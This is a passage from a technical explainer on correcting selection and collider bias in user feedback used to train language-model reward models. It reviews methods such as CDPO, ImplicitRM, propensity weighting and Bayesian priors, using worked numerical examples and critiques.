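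If the logs include rater IDs but not rater traits, engineers can compare labels from the same rater within the same channel. This removes any constant tendency to be strict or generous, whatever its cause. But a rater's labels affect the result only if that rater has judged both kinds of response through that channel, so heavy users dominate. The thumbs ratings in Nam and colleagues' study were too sparse for such comparisons.

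### Averaging over a confounder during training

Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, propose a similar average for a different training method. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the reward model. It trains the language model itself on the comparisons, making the winning response more probable relative to the losing one. The causal version, CDPO, aims for

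P(y beats y′ if we set x, y and y′) = Σ P(y beats y′ | x, y, y′, u) × P(u)

where the sum runs over the values of a recorded confounder u. Ordinary training in effect weights each value of u by how common it is among people who write that kind of prompt. The formula uses its share of the whole population instead.

Le and colleagues apply this to two datasets. In HH-RLHF, u is whether the rater was judging helpfulness or harmlessness. In the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, where preferences are inferred from Reddit votes, u is the forum where the question appeared. Both variables come before the response, so adjusting for them makes sense. Le and colleagues tell users to leave out variables that come after the response, because conditioning on those can open collider paths. This excludes a feedback channel that people choose after reading the response. If the engineers used the channel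 as u anyway, the formula would average two gaps of 7.6 points and return 7.6 points.

Le and colleagues trained three models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. CDPO predicted held-out preferences more accurately than DPO, by 3.1 to 5.9 percentage points on the Reddit data and 0.8 to 2.7 points on HH-RLHF. The reported accuracies are all multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 comparisons and a standard error of about 3 points for each accuracy. When another AI model judged the trained models' responses, CDPO had the highest win rate in five of six settings. In the sixth, the largest model trained on HH-RLHF, CDPO won 57.5 percent of the time, compared with 58.2 percent for DPO and 59.9 percent for a DPO variant.

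These tests can't show that CDPO removed confounding, because the held-out comparisons came from the same confounded sources as the training data. The published algorithm also seems inconsistent with the formula. The formula requires the model to learn how preferences differ between values of u, so each comparison must be matched with the value it came from. The algorithm instead draws values of u at random and attaches them all to every comparison, which in the worked example would be like labelling every form as the work of both an expert and a novice. A model that fitted such data perfectly would learn the same pooled preference under every value of u, and averaging would change nothing. The gains may therefore come from something other than the adjustment.

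The formula closes the path through the rater's trait, as the three-step procedure does, if engineers attach each rater's recorded trait to that rater's own labels. Le and colleagues assume that the data include all the confounders that matter, but neither of their datasets records anything like a rater's strictness.

### Weight each label by its propensity

Inverse-probability weighting models the choice of channel instead of the label. The engineers estimate the probability that each rater would use the form for a given response, called the propensity, and weight each completed form by the inverse of that probability. A form from someone who rarely fills one in gets more weight because it also represents similar people who saw the same kind of response and didn't use the form.

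The table shows the calculation for the forms in the worked example.

| Rater and response | Forms | Propensity | Weight | Weighted forms | Weighted approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, short | 100 | 0.10 | 10 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Expert, short | 500 | 0.50 | 2 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Novice, detailed | 500 | 0.50 | 2 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Expert, detailed | 900 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 1,000 | 400 |

Both kinds of response now have 1,200 approvals out of 2,000, or 60 percent. The weights have restored the original mix of raters, so expertise no longer varies with the channel. Because the calculation uses one channel at a time, its answer for that channel is right even if forms make people harsher.

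The result changes if the engineers estimate propensities from the response alone. Raters used the form for 30 percent of short responses and 70 percent of detailed ones, so every form about a short response gets a weight of 3.33 and every form about a detailed response gets 1.43. Within each kind, experts and novices have the same weight, so approval stays at 46.7 percent for short responses and 54.3 percent for detailed ones. The weights correct the number of forms about each kind of response, but not the mix of experts and novices who filled them out.

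Weighting needs a record of everyone who saw each response, including people who gave no feedback. It also fails if some kind of rater never uses the channel, because there are no labels from those raters to weight. Very small propensities cause a milder version of this problem, because a few labels with huge weights can dominate the estimate. In the example, after weighting, the 600 forms about short responses are only as informative as about 333 equally weighted forms. At the 0.6 percent rate in Nam and colleagues' study, the average weight would be above 160, and the weights for people who seldom click would be much larger.

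Neither weighting nor adjusting for the trait works if satisfaction affects whether raters fill in the form. Suppose raters with the same traits approve of 60 percent of similar responses, and the form is filled in by 20 percent of those who are satisfied and 50 percent of those who are dissatisfied. Only 37.5 percent of the forms then show approval. Weighting doesn't change this figure, because all these raters have the same estimated propensity of 32 percent. A correct propensity must depend on the rater's opinion, which the engineers don't know for anyone who didn't fill in the form.

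### Propensities in published reward models

Two recent methods for training reward models on user behaviour rely on propensities. *CausalRM*, by Wang, Pan and colleagues, addresses errors in labels and users' tendency to give feedback mostly on responses they feel strongly about. It corrects for the errors by changing the training loss to match the loss that correct labels would give. It corrects for the selection by weighting each example using the propensity, which is the probability that a user gives feedback on a given response. The paper reports gains of 49.2 percent on WildGuardMix and 32.7 percent on HarmBench, two tests of whether a trained assistant handles harmful requests safely.

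That definition of propensity includes the response but not the rater's traits. If the estimated propensity is the same for everyone who sees a response, the method would leave the 7.6-point gap in place, even if it accurately predicts which responses attract feedback.

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method, ImplicitRM, in which the propensity clearly depends only on the prompt and the response. The method learns from actions such as copying an answer, which suggest approval but have no negative counterpart. A user who didn't copy a response may have disliked it, or may have liked it but had no use for a copy.

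ImplicitRM trains two predictors on the text. One estimates the probability q that a user likes the response, and the other estimates the probability t that a user is inclined to act. A copy occurs only if both are true, so a copied response counts as liked. For a response that nobody copied, the probability that the user liked it anyway is

q(1 − t) / (1 − qt)

If q is 0.6 and t is 0.5, this is 0.43, so the method counts the response as 43 percent liked and 57 percent disliked. It updates both predictors using these fractions, recalculates the fractions, and repeats.

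The derivation assumes that, for a given prompt and response, liking the response is unrelated to being inclined to act. A trait that affects both breaks this assumption. Suppose the engineers record only approving forms, which stand in for copies. They would have approving forms for 14 percent of short responses and 38 percent of detailed ones. Even if ImplicitRM learned the correct propensities of 30 and 70 percent, it would estimate approval as 14 / 30 = 46.7 percent and 38 / 70 = 54.3 percent, the same false preference as before.

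Learning the correct propensities is also difficult. The copying rate is 20 percent if 80 percent of people like a response and a quarter of those who like it copy it, but also if 25 percent like it and four fifths of those copy it. The formulas treat q and t symmetrically, so we can't tell from the copies alone which is which. The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased assumes that its estimated fractions are correct.

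The researchers tested it on three datasets with known scores. They split the responses into good and bad at the median score, simulated which good responses would be copied, and hid the other labels. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each reward model explained.

| Dataset | Uncopied responses counted as bad | Plain inverse-probability weighting | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
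|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.118 | 0.055 | 0.279 | 0.311 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.146 | 0.148 | 0.475 | 0.521 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.554 | 0.591 | 0.754 | 0.787 |

Plain weighting did poorly partly because it still counted every uncopied response as bad. The researchers also used the reward models to train assistants. With one 7-billion-parameter model, 92.6 percent of responses on HarmBench were safe after training with ImplicitRM, compared with 83.8 percent after training with the simplest reward model.

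These results show that recovering hidden approvals is worthwhile, but the simulation left out the harder problem, in which feedback also depends on the rater and the kind of response. Each response had a single true label and there were no raters, so rater traits could not affect the data. The chance that a response was copied depended only on whether it was good, even though the paper's own motivating example is that people copy factual answers much more often than casual conversation.

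### Model how satisfaction affects feedback

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) try to correct for satisfaction directly. They estimate the overall share of satisfactory responses rather than fitting a reward model, but their approach shows what such a correction requires.

Software first groups the conversations by topic. For each topic, the model has three unknowns: the share q of satisfactory responses, the probability r₊ that a satisfied user gives feedback, and the probability r₋ that a dissatisfied user does. The logs supply only two numbers:

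thumbs-up per conversation = q × r₊

thumbs-down per conversation = (1 − q) × r₋

Suppose 5 percent of responses receive positive feedback and 5 percent receive negative feedback. This could happen if half of the responses are satisfactory and all users give feedback 10 percent of the time. It could also happen if 80 percent are satisfactory, with satisfied users giving feedback 6.25 percent of the time and dissatisfied users 25 percent. Collecting more data from the same buttons would not distinguish these cases, because both produce the same rates.

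Morandi and Viswanathan fill the gap with priors, which are assumptions about the likely values of the unknowns before the model is fitted to the data. They assume that satisfied users give feedback about 7 percent of the time and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to give it, with a fairly wide margin around both figures. They make no strong assumption about q. The model then combines the topic estimates, weighting each by the topic's share of all conversations.

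They tested this on UltraFeedback, counting a response as satisfactory if GPT-4 had scored it at least 7 out of 10. They dropped about half the responses because they did not fit any topic, which left 10,232. They then simulated feedback in which dissatisfied users were more likely to give feedback than satisfied ones, by a factor that varied between topics up to a set maximum. The table shows the error in the estimated share of satisfactory responses, in percentage points.

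| Maximum factor | Raw share of thumbs-up | Weighting by topic | Model with informative priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The model with informative priors was off by 4 to 13 points across the whole range. The paper's abstract gives the error of the raw share as 25 to 43 points, but the range in the results starts at 2.5. At a maximum factor of 10, the four versions without informative priors were off by 22 to 33 points. When satisfaction did not affect feedback, the informative priors made the estimate much less accurate than the raw share, because they corrected for a bias that did not exist.

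The priors also suited the simulation unusually well. The simulated probability that a satisfied user gives feedback varied evenly between 2 and 12 percent, with an average equal to the 7 percent that the researchers assumed. Even so, the model's 95 percent intervals were typically about 40 points wide. They contained the true value in all 50 simulations but were far too wide to detect a preference of 7.6 points.

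Real products may not match these priors. In the Claude data that Sharma and colleagues analysed, thumbs-up outnumbered thumbs-down by about four to one. Many combinations of satisfaction and clicking habits could produce that ratio, so it doesn't disprove the priors, but the priors then determine the estimate. For example, a factor of 2.5 implies that about 91 percent of the responses were satisfactory.

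For a new product, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting the priors from a dashboard by provisionally assuming that half of all responses are satisfactory. The factor is then the number of thumbs-down divided by the number of thumbs-up, which is 0.25 for the Claude data. But putting 0.25 back into the model gives back the assumed 50 percent as the estimate, and the same happens with any other ratio. They argue that wide priors absorb errors in the guess. Wide priors do make the interval reflect the uncertainty better, but the overall counts can't move the estimate away from the guess. To correct it, the engineers would need outside information, such as ratings from a random sample of silent users.

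The model also doesn't close the path through a rater's traits. Its groups are topics, and it assumes that, within a topic, only satisfaction affects who responds. In the worked example, suppose that people who don't fill in the form leave no feedback. Experts are stricter and use the form more, so disapproving raters are 1.7 times as likely as approving ones to fill it in for short responses, and 1.3 times as likely for detailed ones. If the engineers knew both factors, they could recover the 60 percent approval rate for both kinds of response. With a single factor of 1.5, they would get 57 percent for short responses and 64 percent for detailed ones, almost the same false gap as before. To remove the gap, they need to know how the factor differs between the responses they are comparing, and they can't get that from a general prior about feedback buttons.

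### Treat the choice of channel as evidence

A further possibility is to learn from the choice of channel. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* calls this choice a "meta-choice" and models it in two stages. A person first picks a channel and then picks what to express through it. Write r for the reward, meaning how much the person values a given behaviour, and Vᵢ for the average reward of the behaviour that would result from using channel i. The probability of choosing that channel is

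P(channel i) = exp(β₀Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β₀Vⱼ)

Within channel i, the probability of giving feedback c is

P(c | channel i) = exp(βᵢ r(c)) / Σ exp(βᵢ r(c′))

where r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that c asks for and the sum covers all the feedback that the person could have given. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the likelihood of what the person did. The learning system then looks for rewards that make this likelihood high. The number β₀ measures how reliably people choose the most useful channel. At zero, they choose at random.

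The paper tests the idea with simulated people supervising a robot that must cross a grid to a goal while avoiding lava. A person can correct the robot's path or switch it off. In one layout, every available correction leads through lava, so switching off is best. A robot that considers the rejected corrections becomes more confident that lava is bad. In another layout, a correction is best, and the person's decision not to switch the robot off shows that reaching the goal matters. In both layouts, robots that considered the rejected options chose better routes in new environments than robots that considered only the feedback given. The advantage grew with β₀ and vanished when β₀ was zero.

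The model can do harm if people don't choose the way it assumes. Suppose a robot is undecided between two theories about what a person wants. Under the first, switching off is worth one unit more than a correction, and under the second it is worth one unit less. With β₀ set to 2, seeing the person switch it off raises the robot's confidence in the first theory from 50 to 88 percent. If the person picked a button at random, the confidence should have stayed at 50 percent. The paper tested the effect of such errors by varying the assumed and true values of β₀ between 0 and 10, with 50 randomly chosen reward functions. When people chose at random, assuming otherwise led to large errors in the robot's beliefs and noticeably worse behaviour. When people chose at least moderately well, using the wrong value did little damage. The paper therefore recommends dropping the assumption if people seem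 to choose channels poorly.

Users of a chat assistant choose a feedback channel for many reasons unrelated to which one would improve the response most. Clicking a thumb is quicker than filling in a form, and some users don't notice the other options. According to the paper, the model could include the effort each channel takes, but the engineers would then have to estimate that effort too.

It also assumes that everyone shares the same reward and chooses channels in the same way, so it does not close the path through a rater's traits. In the worked example, detailed responses receive more forms, although no rater dislikes detail. A model that treats a form as a sign that the response needed fixing would count those extra forms as evidence against detail, which could turn the false preference for detail into a false preference for brevity.

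The engineers could let both stages depend on the rater's trait, so that experts and novices have their own habits and standards. The model then requires the same data as adjustment or weighting, plus a theory of why people choose channels. The theory is worth adding mainly when there is good evidence that satisfaction drives the choice, because adjustment and weighting can't handle that case.

### Choosing a correction

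Which method to use depends mostly on what the logs contain. The table starts with the most informative logs and applies if users chose the channel after reading the response.

| What the logs contain | Preferred correction |
|---|---|
| Rater traits, and everyone who saw each response | Weight by propensities that depend on both the rater and the response, and compare the result with adjustment for channel and trait. |
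| Rater traits, but only for people who gave feedback | Adjust for channel and trait together, using population shares from another source. |
| Rater identifiers without traits | Compare each rater's own labels within a channel, or use past ratings as a measure of strictness. |
| Labels from all channels, with nothing about the raters | Pool the channels without adjusting if everyone gave a label, and calculate how large a channel effect would change the conclusion. |
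| Labels from volunteers only, with nothing about the raters | Treat small preferences as unknown. Any correction rests on assumptions that the data can't check. |

With the richest logs, the engineers can also combine weighting and adjustment in a doubly robust estimate. They predict every rater's label from the rater's traits and the response, then use the weighted labels to correct the predictions. The result is accurate if either the propensities or the predictions are right, but not if both leave out the trait that matters.

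The table omits propensities based only on the response because they leave the mix of raters unchanged. They can still help give enough weight in training to kinds of response that attract little feedback, but they don't correct collider bias.

If satisfaction drives the choice of channel, even the first row is not enough. The engineers would need to model how satisfaction affects feedback, using response rates measured in their own product. They could measure those rates by randomly assigning channels to a small group of users, which would also show how close each correction comes to the target preference.
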